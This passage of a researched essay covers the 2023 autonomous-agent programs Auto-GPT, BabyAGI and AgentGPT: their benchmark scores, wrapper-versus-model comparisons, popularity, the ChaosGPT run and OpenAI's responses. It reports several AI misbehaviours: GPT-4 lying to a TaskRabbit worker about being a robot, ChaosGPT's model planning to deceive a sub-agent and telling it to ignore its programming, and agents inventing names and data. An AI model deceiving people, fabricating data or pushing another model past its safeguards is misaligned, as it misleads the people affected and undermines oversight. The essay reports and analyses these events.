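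Better evidence came within months, when other people built wrappers that chose their own tools. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists scores on GAIA's private test questions for several systems that used GPT-4. Auto-GPT scored 5%, a wrapper called Chamomile nearly 15%, and one called FRIDAY 24%. MMAC-Copilot, which divides the work among several agents, reached 26%. Differences between releases of GPT-4 cannot explain much of this gap, because without a wrapper the original scored 4% and the newer GPT-4 Turbo under 7%.

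Auto-GPT was a poor wrapper even by the standards of its time, and a better one could answer about five times as many questions. Its developers could have fixed a good deal without OpenAI's help. But the best of these wrappers failed three-quarters of the questions, while people answered 91% correctly. On Level 3, FRIDAY and MMAC-Copilot both scored only about 6%.

### Where 48 runs broke down

GAIA marks only the final answer. The best record from 2023 of why agents failed is *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). The researchers built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave each the same twelve tasks, which ranged from finding a password in a file system to using a fake email to steal the university login of a student who had agreed to take part. People watched the runs, checked actions that could affect the outside world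 and overrode the models' refusals, but generally did not help.

Of the 48 runs, nine succeeded and three partly succeeded. The agent that came closest to setting up a Bitcoin wallet created one but then got stuck in a loop trying to find its credentials.

Many of the failures resembled those of the hobbyists' programs:

- **Repetition.** For one agent, more than half of the unfinished tasks ended in a loop in which it never tried a new way to fix the problem.
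- **Invention.** Asked for a company's new employees, an agent made up names and email addresses. Another, which had to count the dogs in a picture, decided to train its own image-recognition model and invented the data for it.
- **Wrong diagnosis.** An agent that had to make a phone call through an online service concluded that its login details were invalid. Agents often blamed their credentials when the real cause was a mistake in their code or a missing piece of software.
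- **Poor delegation.** Agents handed tasks to copies of themselves and left out essential information, such as passwords, that the copies could not see.

The attempt to steal the login shows how such errors combine. GPT-4 first asked a copy of itself to research the student but did not mention Harvard, so the copy researched somebody else with the same name. GPT-4 wrote a personal email based on that research. It then tried to imitate Harvard's login page from a summary of the page's code, but the result was unconvincing. Finally, it tried to rent web space but got stuck clicking the wrong part of a sign-up form. The run took more than a hundred actions, most of them sensible on their own.

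The experiment also allows a small comparison between the effects of the wrapper and the model. GPT-4 ran in two wrappers. The simpler one let it only run commands and write down its reasoning, while the fuller one also let it browse the web and delegate. The results list the agents by number, but descriptions of individual runs show that the best agent, with four completed tasks, was GPT-4 in the fuller wrapper. GPT-4 in the simpler wrapper completed at most two, as did a pre-release version of GPT-4 in nearly the same fuller wrapper. This suggests that the wrapper and the model's later training made about the same difference, though twelve tasks with one run of each are weak evidence.

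Kinniment and colleagues also reached a mixed conclusion. In their experience, the quality of the wrapper and the prompts significantly affected the agents, and small changes to the wrapper might affect loops in particular. They did not expect larger models to fix the loops predictably. But they thought it highly unlikely that casual users of these models could build an agent able to survive and spread by itself unless they could fine-tune the model.

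### How much training a wrapper is worth

In December 2023, the researchers behind *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* tried to put a wrapper's contribution and a model's on one scale. They asked how much more computation a developer would have to spend on training to get the same improvement without the wrapper. They called the answer the compute-equivalent gain:

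```
Train with compute C, no addition:     score p
Train with compute C, plus addition:   score p*
Train with compute C′, no addition:    score p*

compute-equivalent gain  =  C′ / C
```

A gain of 5 means that the addition raised the score as much as five times the training would have. The paper estimated a gain above 10 for agents, based on the programming results of the wrapper LATS. Most of the additions it surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20. Even an addition as simple as asking a model to reason step by step had a gain of at least 9 on several tests, though a check with newer models found smaller gains.

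These figures seem hard to reconcile with Auto-GPT's two extra answers on GAIA. Part of the explanation is that a wrapper's gain depends on the task. The researchers found that Toolformer, a model trained to use several tools, gained a factor of more than 20 on questions of fact and arithmetic but showed no significant gain in translation, even though one of its tools was a translator. LATS worked on short programs that it could run and test, so it could discard wrong attempts before answering, but an agent told to increase somebody's net worth has no such test.

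The estimates are also rough. The team ran no experiments and combined results from other people's papers, which often allowed only a lower bound. For one test of LATS on general questions, they estimated a factor of about 400 from two data points and called it very uncertain. For some wrappers the ratio has no meaning, because the bare model cannot do the task however long a company trains it. For example, a model with no browser cannot look up today's weather. The paper therefore gives no figure for Auto-GPT, which it mentions only as an example.

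It did find that many additions start to work only once a model is large enough. That fits Yang and colleagues' results, in which GPT-4 won nearly half the ALFWorld games and GPT-3.5 won almost none with the same wrapper. These results suggest that a wrapper multiplies the ability a model already has, so it adds little when that ability is very small.

### The same comparison with later models

The scores from 2023 are out of date, but researchers can now more easily study whether the model or the wrapper matters more, because they can test many models in many wrappers at once.

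For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine sets of tasks, at a cost of about $40,000. For some tasks they compared a specialised wrapper with a general one. The general wrapper had much in common with Auto-GPT. It made plans, acted in a loop of up to 200 steps, and could search Google, read web pages, edit files and run code. The specialised wrapper did better in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on repairing software, though the general one was usually cheaper. Two years after Auto-GPT, and with far better models, using one set of prompts for every job still usually gave worse results on these tasks.

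Some of the old problems with tools also remained. In roughly 40% of the failed tasks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file. On two of the sets of tasks, almost every run had at least one failed use of a tool. But agents now often recovered, and those that corrected a mistake partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed.

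The most striking effect of a wrapper came from the test on scientific papers, CORE-Bench. In December 2025, the team reported in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* that the researcher Nicholas Carlini had replaced their own wrapper, CORE-Agent, with Anthropic's Claude Code. They checked his results for four of Anthropic's models:

| Model | In CORE-Agent | In Claude Code | Change in points |
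|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% | −9 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% | +14 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% | +18 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% | +36 |

Opus 4.5's score nearly doubled when it ran in Claude Code instead of CORE-Agent, and it rose to 95% after the team corrected grading errors. The Claude Code run was also cheaper, costing $87 against more than $150, according to the benchmark's public leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*. In CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 had looked worse than the older Opus 4.1. Someone who had tested it only in CORE-Agent would have blamed the model for a fault in the wrapper, and the critics of Auto-GPT may have made the same mistake about GPT-4.

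In another test, the same model gained nothing from the same wrapper. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Code with a very simple loop, in which Opus 4.5 takes an action, sees the result and repeats. When METR resampled its results many times, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of the samples. OpenAI's Codex did no better with GPT-5 than METR's own wrapper, which has the model propose several actions and rate them. One explanation METR offered is that companies design these products for people who check in on the work, whereas its tests run without a user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

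The two tests suggest that Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code mainly because CORE-Agent had held it back, rather than because Claude Code gave it a new ability. Kapoor's team considered the possibility that detailed instructions which had helped weaker models got in the way of a stronger one. If so, a simple loop may be enough to bring out most of what a good model can do, and an elaborate wrapper can do more harm than good.

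### Which difference is larger

Three kinds of result bear on how much a wrapper can add, and at first they seem to conflict. In large comparisons that average over many tasks, the model matters more than the wrapper. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three open models in three wrappers on 642 programming tasks. One wrapper offered a single tool and stopped any command after 30 seconds, while the others had special tools for searching and editing and no such limit. The difficulty of the task explained 32% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the model 2.7% and the wrapper 0.3%. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) covered eight models, four wrappers and many sets of tasks. After adjusting for difficulty, the gap between the best and worst model was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst wrapper.

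*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) argues the opposite. On one programming test, six leading models in a standard wrapper scored within five points of each other, from 41.0% to 45.9%. But on another, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 68% to 34% when it was moved from a specialised wrapper to Kapoor and colleagues' general one, and GPT-5's fell from 46% to 12%. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* also calls the choice of wrapper the biggest single influence on a test's result, and reports differences of up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

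The studies conflict largely because they compare different things. The six leading models were similar in ability, so their results were bound to differ little, and the general wrapper was poorly suited to the task. Models from different generations differ much more. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, reports that in one unchanged wrapper the score on a well-known programming test rose from 49% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 73% with Opus 4, a later model. That comparison is more relevant to hobbyists who kept their wrapper and waited for better models.

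An average effect close to zero can also hide large effects, if a wrapper helps one model and hinders another. *When Agents Fail* (2026) tested four models in four wrappers on 89 tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The best wrapper differed from model to model. MiniMax, a Chinese model, scored 18 points higher in one wrapper than in another.

Small samples also exaggerate the differences between wrappers. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found that GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks moved by 27 points between wrappers, but that gap was 4 tasks out of 15, each tried once. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) points out that earlier comparisons of wrappers ran each combination only once or twice, so nobody can tell how much of a five- or seven-point gap would disappear on a rerun.

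Stronger models seem to depend less on their wrappers. In the survey, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores range from 33.6% to 53.6% across wrappers, a spread of 20 points. Scores for the later Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 range from 73.2% to 77.6%, a spread of about four points, though this covers fewer wrappers and combines two models. *Harness-Bench* (2026) tested ten models in seven wrappers and found the same tendency on one measure of success, where models with higher average scores tended to vary less between wrappers (a correlation of −0.73). On another measure the correlation was slightly positive, so the pattern is still uncertain.

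If it holds, wrappers mattered more in 2023 than they do now, because GPT-4 had little room for error and a very small context window. *What Does a Harness Buy?* cites a study in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score when the window held only 20,000 tokens. The standard GPT-4 of 2023 had well under half of that. Auto-GPT's clumsy memory was therefore a more serious fault then than it would be today.

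With strong models, the choice of wrapper may mainly affect how much an agent costs to run. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one wrapper and 2.6 million in another. Hobbyists who pay for every call therefore still have a good reason to write a better loop.

The division between wrapper and model has become less clear because companies can now train a model for a particular wrapper. Kapoor's team suspected that Anthropic had tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code. Another study cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* found that models fine-tuned on records from one wrapper lost as much as 29 points when researchers moved them to another, while models without that training varied far less. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Grok 4 scored 14 to 16 points higher in the wrapper of its developer, xAI, than in an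 independent one. The survey puts the usual advantage of developers' own wrappers at only 2 to 4% and attributes it to choices such as better prompts and extra computation, which outsiders could copy, unlike the training. Kapoor's team expected independent wrapper authors to fall behind because they would have to rework their code for each new model, while the developer could also adapt the model to its code.

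## Whether the popularity meant real use or real harm

Auto-GPT worked poorly even by the standards of its time, yet it had 100,000 stars on GitHub by 21 April 2023, three weeks after Richards posted his demonstration. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* called the traction of autonomous agents undeniable but said it was unclear how useful they were for real tasks. Starring a project takes one click, so the count alone doesn't show how many people ran the program or whether it harmed anyone.

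### Stars, forks and followers

The counts below come from Know Your Meme, Sequoia Capital and three sites that track software projects: Tech Garden's *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023), Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / Significant-Gravitas / AutoGPT* and Trendshift's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* (2026). A fork is a copy of a project's code that a GitHub user makes under their own account.

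| Date | Stars | Forks | New stars per day since the row above | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 April 2023 | over 33,000 | – | – | Know Your Meme |
| 15 April 2023 | 67,717 | 9,729 | about 11,600 | Tech Garden |
| 21 April 2023 | 100,000 | – | about 5,400 | Sequoia Capital |
| Spring 2024 | 161,310 | 42,098 | about 170 | Ecosyste.ms |
| 27 November 2026 | 188,200 | 46,800 | about 28 | Trendshift |

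By 21 April 2023 the project had more than half the stars it would have in late 2026. In the autumn of 2026 it was gaining about 14 a day.

Forks grew faster than stars, from one for every seven stars in April 2023 to one for every four in 2026. A fork suggests a little more commitment than a star, because programmers usually make one before they propose a change to a project. Trendshift counted 1,412 accepted changes to the code in 61 days that autumn, which shows that developers were still busy but is little evidence of how many people used the software.

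BabyAGI had about 12,000 stars when Auto-GPT passed 100,000. Auto-GPT's chat group on Discord had over 50,000 members when the project had 157,000 stars, according to OpenUK's profile of Richards. Joining such a group takes as little effort as giving a star, and people who lose interest rarely bother to leave.

Other programmers also built on the originals within weeks. Nicola Bianzino, chief technology officer of the consultancy EY, told VentureBeat that there were already many versions and that he did not know how they differed. Some developers were starting to run Auto-GPT on their phones.

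### What a star measures

Sequoia Capital noted that Auto-GPT had more GitHub stars than Go, a programming language from Google, or Kubernetes, which companies use to run software across many servers. Both had been in everyday commercial use for years, and more people almost certainly depended on them than on Auto-GPT. The comparison mostly shows that stars are a poor measure of use.

Borges and Valente (2018), in *What's in a GitHub Star?*, asked 791 developers why they had recently starred a particular project. Respondents could give more than one reason. About 52% said they liked the project, 51% wanted to find it again later, and 37% had used it or were using it. If the last figure held for Auto-GPT, about 37,000 of the first 100,000 people to star it would have run it. The true share was probably lower, because the survey covered well-established projects, whereas many people starred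 Auto-GPT in the week they first heard of it. Running it also took some skill with a terminal and an API key.

Stars also correspond only loosely to downloads. Koch, Klein and Johns compared the two for software in three web programming languages. The correlation, which is 1 when two numbers rise together in perfect proportion and 0 when they have no linear relationship, ranged from 0.14 for JavaScript to 0.47 for PHP. For JavaScript, the researchers also measured how much websites used each piece of software. Stars had a correlation of 0.61 with this use, close to the 0.63 for downloads, so a star count is some evidence of use. These findings may not apply to Auto-GPT, because Richards wrote it in Python, which the study did not cover, and few projects have become famous so fast.

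An experiment from the same spring tested whether stars bring users. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, took 622 Python packages that had first appeared in the last week of April 2023. They asked people they knew to star 100 of them, and bought 50 more stars for each of 25 packages in that group. They found no effect on downloads three months later. Each package received at most dozens of extra stars, so a project with 100,000 might still gain users from its fame. But the result is some evidence against assuming that developers install packages simply because they have many stars.

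Some projects buy GitHub stars. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars in GitHub* (2024) found that this trade surged in 2024, a year after Auto-GPT's rise. Fake stars are therefore unlikely to explain Auto-GPT's popularity, which also fits the attention the project was getting on Twitter and in the press at the time.

### The missing figures on use

Better evidence would be the number of installations, the number of calls agents made to OpenAI's API, or the share of users who ran an agent again a week later. Auto-GPT and BabyAGI ran on their users' own computers, and GitHub does not readily show even how many people visit a project's page. OpenAI was in the best position to count the agents' calls, since Auto-GPT's standard prompt made its calls easy to recognise. Neither OpenAI nor the two hobbyists appear to have published such figures.

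AgentGPT ran on its makers' website, so they could count its users. They told VentureBeat that it had over 280,000 users after nine days, when it had about 14,000 stars. At about 20 users per star, stars greatly understated how many people tried a program that anybody could open in a browser. The makers formed a company called Reworkd, and Asim Shrestha, one of its three founders, put the number of users at over 500,000 within weeks of the launch (*Reworkd Raises $1.25M in Pre-Seed Funding*, 2023).

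Many people tried AgentGPT, but that doesn't mean they relied on it. thenote.app's *After AgentGPT’s success, Reworkd pivots to web-scraping AI agents* gives a peak of more than 100,000 daily users in the first week. Because the total was growing so fast, these could have been returning users or new ones each day. Later figures suggest that growth soon slowed. Shrestha (2024), in *Reworkd Raises Seed Round, Bringing Total Funding to $4M+*, reported over a million users in total in July 2024, fifteen months after the launch. That was only about twice the number from the first weeks. None of these announcements gives the number of people who got a useful result.

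Judging by these figures, several hundred thousand people were probably curious enough to give an agent a goal. Far fewer can have used one regularly, given how often the agents failed, but nobody outside the companies can say how many.

### From loops to workflows

The makers' later decisions are better evidence of what people would pay for. AgentGPT's founders were the first to change course. In the July 2023 announcement, Shrestha wrote that they had quickly realised a general-purpose agent tool was not feasible. Reworkd turned to web scraping, the automatic collection of data from websites. According to its page on Product Hunt, a site where companies announce new products, its software uses a language model to write the code that collects the data and to repair that code when it stops working. The code does the routine collecting, so the model no longer has to choose every step of every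 run.

Auto-GPT also became a company, which raised $12 million in October 2023 from GitHub and the venture capital firm Redpoint, according to Brevis Research's *AutoGPT* (2026). Redpoint's *AutoGPT* confirms that the firm first invested that year. The company hired most of the code's maintainers, according to AI Engineer's *AutoGPT* (2026). The program's faults were widely known by October, so the investors were probably paying more for a famous name and a team than for the loop itself.

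The company then built a different product, the AutoGPT Platform. Vibe Agent Making's *AutoGPT Got 100K Stars and Then What?* (2026) dates this major rewrite to July 2024. Users connect blocks on a screen, each of which does one thing. A morning news briefing, for example, might use one block to fetch headlines, another to have a model summarise them and a third to email the summary. The person who connects the blocks decides what happens and in what order, so the model writes the summary but cannot choose to do something else, such as open a Twitter account.

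AI Engineer reports that the original AutoGPT agent remains available as AutoGPT Classic, so Vibe Agent Making, which sells audit records for agents, went too far in arguing that the program people had starred no longer exists. But the stars carried over from the original agent to the newer product, so the 188,200 stars counted in November 2026 don't measure interest in unsupervised loops.

Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI as a snapshot from September 2024 and reused the name for a new framework. The notice on *BabyAGI* says he "has never held a job as a developer" and warns that the framework is not meant for real work that people depend on. He wanted to share ideas and start discussions. He had never tried to sell the original program, so his archiving it is weak evidence about demand.

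The other two cases, AutoGPT and Reworkd, are more informative. Their founders had investors, large audiences and a strong incentive to sell the original idea if customers would pay for it, but both teams narrowed it. This is good evidence that an open-ended loop of the quality available in 2023 could not support a business, but not that people disliked the idea of an agent working by itself. Half a million people had tried one within weeks, and the rapid spread of OpenClaw in 2026 suggests that many still wanted one.

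The move to workflows did not put a person back in charge of every step either. According to OpenAlternative's *AutoGPT*, agents on the platform run on a schedule, draft marketing campaigns overnight and alert the user when they need a decision. Users gave up watching, much as they did in continuous mode. The platform did take away most of the model's freedom to choose the next step, but a feature called AutoPilot has partly restored it by building agents from a user's plain-English description of a job. The user can still inspect the steps in advance, which was impossible with Auto-GPT because it chose each step only after seeing the result of the last.

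### ChaosGPT

The best-known attempt to do harm with Auto-GPT began on 5 April 2023, when an anonymous user posted a video of a run called ChaosGPT. The Vice article *Someone Asked An Autonomous AI To Destroy Humanity* (Koebler, 2023) lists the five goals the user gave the program: destroy humanity, dominate the world, spread chaos, control people by manipulating them, and become immortal.

The user turned on continuous mode, which let the program run without requiring approval. According to Republic World's *What is ChaosGPT, the evil twin of AutoGPT*, Auto-GPT then displayed its standard warning about the mode, and the user typed "y" at the prompt to continue.

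The model first planned to find the most destructive weapons available to humans and work out how to use them. It searched Google and picked out the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear bomb the Soviet Union tested in 1961, from a news article. It then planned a tweet about the bomb to attract followers interested in such weapons.

The main model then started a second agent, which ran on GPT-3.5, to do more research. The second agent generated a reply saying it was focused only on peace. The main model generated a plan to deceive the second agent and instructions telling it to ignore its programming. When this failed, the main model went back to searching Google by itself.

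By the time Koebler wrote about the run, its only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers. One was about the Tsar Bomba, and the other called for eliminating human beings. A member of Auto-GPT's Discord group had posted the video with the comment "This is not funny," but Koebler disagreed, at least for the time being.

Futurism described a second video, from the same run or a later one, in which the model generated text saying that destroying humanity might require more power and resources than it had, so it would start with a more achievable goal, control through manipulation. On 9 April, according to Know Your Meme, the Twitter account began trying to recruit internet personalities. The first video had over 119,000 views within a week, far more than the tweets had likes, so most of ChaosGPT's audience came from a person's decision to film it.

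Neither Koebler nor Know Your Meme reports how the ChaosGPT experiment ended or mentions anyone stopping it. A user on OpenAI's developer forum asked how anyone could know that ChaosGPT was still running, and thought it would stop when its owner switched off the laptop. The owner most likely lost interest. OpenAI could have refused the calls, since ChaosGPT used its official API, but there is no report that it did.

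All the evidence comes from videos that the owner chose to publish. An owner who wanted an audience had good reason to show the most alarming moments, and even these were web searches, tweets and an argument with another chatbot.

The case also bears on who controlled the agent. The user chose the goals and removed the approval step, and Richards's warning made no difference. OpenAI's training probably explains why the second agent refused, but the main model, which the user also reached through OpenAI, kept working towards the goals. ChaosGPT lost only a research assistant, because the main model could do the same searches.

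### Bills and other losses

Users were the most exposed to losses because they paid for every call. VentureBeat listed large OpenAI bills among the risks of agents, along with fraud, cyberattacks and unintended purchases. It presented all of these as possibilities and gave no examples.

At the rate of $18 an hour worked out earlier for a fairly busy agent on GPT-4, a loop left running for a 48-hour weekend would have cost $864. A spending limit in the user's OpenAI account would have ended the run much sooner, and Sequoia Capital noted that agents could also hit the API's limits. No well-documented case of a ruinous bill from Auto-GPT or BabyAGI seems to exist. Smaller unexpected charges were probably common, but people have little reason to write about losing $30 to a stuck program.

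AI Engineer's summary of a talk by members of the AutoGPT team mentions prompt injection as a security concern but describes no attack on a user.

### Whether weakness or intervention prevented harm

The recorded harm in 2023 was therefore some wasted money and an unpleasant Twitter account. Whether that is reassuring depends on why nothing worse happened. If the agents were too weak to do more harm, that protection would disappear as models improved, but if people or companies stopped them, the same measures might also work on stronger agents.

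Weakness is the better explanation for why ChaosGPT got no further than searching and tweeting. Its owner had turned off the approval step and wanted it to continue, and no outsider is known to have interfered. The tests by Kinniment and colleagues support this explanation, since the agent that tried to steal a student's login failed even though the researchers overrode its refusals.

In ordinary use, the two explanations are harder to separate. Users may have prevented some damage by typing "n" at Auto-GPT's approval prompt when the model proposed something foolish. Nobody has published a count of how often they did, or of how often spending limits stopped an agent, which leaves no public trace.

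AgentGPT had far more known users than either of the other programs. Hundreds of thousands of people could give its first version any goal they liked without much risk to others, because its makers had not yet given it a way to browse the web or send anything to anyone. Adam Watkins, another of its founders, told VentureBeat that the demonstration version had no access to other tools or platforms. Once it did, he said, the team would log what the agents did and let users confirm actions before they happened.

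Some harm may also have escaped notice. A person who receives a fraudulent email cannot tell whether an agent, a chatbot user or a human fraudster wrote it. The agents' poor performance makes a large amount of hidden harm unlikely, but a modest amount of spam from agents would have been indistinguishable from other spam.

Some of these protections would have lasted longer than others. Under Auto-GPT's default settings, users would still have had to approve each command after switching to a stronger model. Those in continuous mode, which skipped this step, were protected by GPT-4's inability to finish the job, and a stronger model would have removed that protection.

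## How OpenAI and other model developers responded

OpenAI could have made Auto-GPT and BabyAGI much harder to run, but its 2023 policies, announcements and US Senate testimony describe no attempt to do so. It had tested GPT-4 in a similar loop before release, and it later sold its own versions of many of the parts hobbyists had built.

### What OpenAI had tested before release

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the risk report released with the model in March 2023, describes a test by Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC put GPT-4 in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a rented server, a little money and an account with a language-model API, could earn more money, copy itself and become more robust. Auto-GPT soon gave hobbyists a similar setup, with a default goal of increasing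 its net worth. Richards had named the pre-release safety tests as an inspiration for the program.

In one of ARC's tasks, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-jobs site, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to block software. The worker asked whether it was a robot. When prompted to reason aloud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell later concluded that people had given the model more direction than the system card suggested. Overall, ARC found the model ineffective at copying itself, gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.

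That finding was preliminary because ARC had tested early versions of GPT-4 and could not fine-tune them. The released version had a longer context window and solved some problems better. OpenAI acknowledged that ARC would have to test the final version, and do its own fine-tuning, before anyone could judge the risk reliably, but it released the model anyway. Hobbyists then ran the final version in loops without ARC's supervision, and their agents also accomplished little.

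GPT-4 did better in another test, in which an outside tester prompted it using the ReAct method. It had a web search, a vector-database search of scientific papers, and tools for finding, modifying and buying chemicals. The goal was to find a compound similar to a leukaemia drug, alter it so that no patent covered it, and buy it. When the model entered a compound's name where a tool needed a chemical formula in a special notation, the tool returned an error and the model looked up the formula. The tester found chemicals for sale with these tools, and OpenAI warned that the same method could find substitutes for dangerous compounds.

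The company therefore had evidence that a loop with a broad goal failed and that one with a narrow goal and suitable tools could work. Users of Auto-GPT reached a similar conclusion over the following months.

### Plugins, a week before Auto-GPT

OpenAI was also preparing to connect its models to tools. It announced plugins for ChatGPT in a short post, *ChatGPT plugins*, on 23 March 2023, the same date as Willison (2023). That was a week after Richards's first thread and a week before he put Auto-GPT on GitHub. The post explains that a language model by itself can only "emit text", and that "another process" has to follow any instructions in the text, which is also how a model and its wrapper divide the work.

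The two projects gave models similar tools under very different conditions.

| | ChatGPT plugins | Auto-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Web | OpenAI's browser could fetch pages but not submit forms | The model could search and read pages, and run commands that used the internet |
| Code | Ran on OpenAI's computers, cut off from the internet | Ran on the user's computer |
| When it acted | In response to a user's explicit request | At every step, until the user stopped it or the model declared the task complete |
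| Who could use it | People whom OpenAI admitted from a waiting list | Anyone with an API key |

OpenAI said it was cautious because its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails, carry out prompt injection and bypass safety restrictions. It gave people access slowly so that it could study the effects. Auto-GPT, which also ran on OpenAI's models, exposed its users to the same kinds of risk with fewer safeguards.

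When OpenAI announced plugins, it acknowledged that many developers were experimenting with similar ideas. It also promised to let developers use plugins in their own applications within months. So before most people had heard of Auto-GPT, OpenAI had committed to selling models that used tools.

### The powers OpenAI held

Until late 2022, OpenAI had a more direct way of controlling wrappers, because developers had to submit their applications for review. On an old form, OpenAI promised to reply, usually within two business days, with an approval, a request for more information or a refusal. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023), the company clarified in February 2021 that developers could not build tweet generators. It loosened its control in October 2022 by letting developers launch without waiting for approval, and in November it stopped requiring them to register.

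In March 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT and Whisper APIs* attributed the end of pre-launch review of applications to better automated monitoring. OpenAI argued that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively and cause developers less trouble, according to a passage quoted in a thread on its developer forum, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*. The company said in Engadget's *OpenAI will let developers build ChatGPT into their apps* that it had approved "the overwhelming majority" of applications anyway.

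By the spring of 2023, developers no longer had to show OpenAI a program built on its models before releasing it. Under the rules of early 2022, a website such as AgentGPT would have needed OpenAI's approval, and the company might have questioned a program whose default goals included growing a Twitter account. Auto-GPT might still have escaped review, because Richards only published code and each user ran a separate copy.

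OpenAI kept considerable power over anyone who used its models. The last three rows below come from its *Terms of Use* (2023), dated the day the company released GPT-4.

| Power | What OpenAI could do |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | Choose which customers could reach GPT-4 through the API |
| Rate and spending limits | Slow a customer's program or stop it at a set cost |
| Prices | Raise them on 14 days' notice, or at once for a service still in beta |
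| Suspension | Block a customer who broke the terms, posed a security risk or seemed to be committing fraud |
| Termination | End an agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice, or at once for a serious breach of the usage rules |

OpenAI did not need a rule against loops in order to stop one, since it could end any customer's access for any reason.

### What the rules said about autonomous use

OpenAI's usage policies of February 2023 prohibited using its models for certain purposes, such as fraud, malware, harassment and activities with a high risk of physical or economic harm. They did not prohibit programs that chose their own next step, or require a person to approve each action. OpenAI's terms prohibited customers from using automated methods to extract output "except as permitted through the API". A program that operated the ChatGPT website by itself would therefore have broken the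 terms, but Auto-GPT sent its prompts through the API, which was allowed.

Some of the general rules did affect agents. Automated systems had to tell people they were dealing with an AI, and customers could not pass off a model's output as a person's work. An agent that ran a Twitter account without disclosing that it was an AI might have broken both rules. OpenAI also told customers to check the accuracy of output as their use required, including through human review. A user who turned on continuous mode for an important job would have ignored this advice.

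ChaosGPT was the most obvious case for OpenAI to act on, because its owner had told it to destroy humanity and manipulate people. OpenAI could have suspended the owner's account under its ban on violent content or its ban on deceptive activity.

OpenAI's policies, announcements and Senate evidence contain no record that it used its powers against ChaosGPT, Auto-GPT, BabyAGI or AgentGPT, though it may have closed individual accounts without announcing it. Its waiting list kept many hobbyists from using GPT-4, but OpenAI had set up the list before the programs appeared and applied it to everyone. In July 2023, when the agents were already famous, OpenAI opened GPT-4 to all existing customers who had paid a bill, so it probably did not want to stop the agents.

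### Karpathy's praise and Altman's evidence

Karpathy, who had returned to OpenAI in February 2023, helped make Auto-GPT famous when he called "AutoGPTs" the next frontier of prompt engineering on 2 April. He compared a call to GPT to a computer instruction, which a programmer can combine with others to make a program. Although the post was personal, it suggests that enthusiasm for the loops was acceptable inside OpenAI.

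In his written testimony to the U.S. Senate in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not mention Auto-GPT or any other agent built by outsiders (Altman, 2023, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*). He cited ARC's test of GPT-4's ability to "carry out certain autonomous actions" as an example of outside scrutiny. He also described AI systems as "still human-directed" because they tried to follow their users' instructions. This was true of Auto-GPT in that a person chose its goals, but in continuous mode the user gave no further direction. The testimony does not cover that case.

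Altman presented the API as a safety measure. Because OpenAI kept its best models on its own computers, it could watch for misuse with automated systems and human reviewers, then warn customers or act against them. He asked Congress to consider licences for models above a certain level of ability. Such a licence would have applied to companies like OpenAI, but not to someone like Nakajima, who wrote code around a finished model.

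Senators sent further questions after the hearing. Altman's (2023) replies, in *Questions for the Record*, do not discuss agents either, but one answer on legal liability is still relevant. He proposed that AI services, companies that build on them and users should share responsibility "for the choices that they each control". A court would consider whether the developer had set clear rules and reasonable safeguards, and whether the user had ignored the rules or defeated the safeguards. In Auto-GPT's case, this would count against a user who caused harm after turning off the approval step. Richards's responsibility would be less clear, since he supplied both the approval step and the option to turn it off.

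### Function calling and the Assistants API

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI introduced function calling. A programmer could send the model a list of functions, such as one that looks up the weather, with a description of each. OpenAI had fine-tuned new versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to detect when a function would help and to reply with the function's name and arguments in JSON. The programmer's code still had to run the function and return the result to the model.

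Auto-GPT had relied on instructions in its prompt about the format of every reply to get the same behaviour. This often worked but was fragile, as the formatting error in the weather run and Vicuna's zero scores show. OpenAI could make the behaviour more reliable by training the model for it. It advised developers to ask for the user's confirmation before actions with real consequences, such as sending an email or making a purchase. This was close to Auto-GPT's default, but OpenAI left the decision to the developer.

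In November, at its first developer conference, OpenAI announced the Assistants API. The service stored conversation history on OpenAI's servers and offered function calling and built-in tools for running code and searching documents. Hobbyists had written their own code for much of this in the spring. OpenAI described the API as a first step towards helping developers build "agent-like experiences".

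The company also announced GPT-4 Turbo, which could take in about 300 pages of text and cost less. At its prices of 1 cent per thousand tokens of prompt and 3 cents per thousand tokens of reply, the typical Auto-GPT step worked out earlier would have cost:

```
4 × $0.01  +  0.5 × $0.03  =  $0.055   (GPT-4: $0.15)
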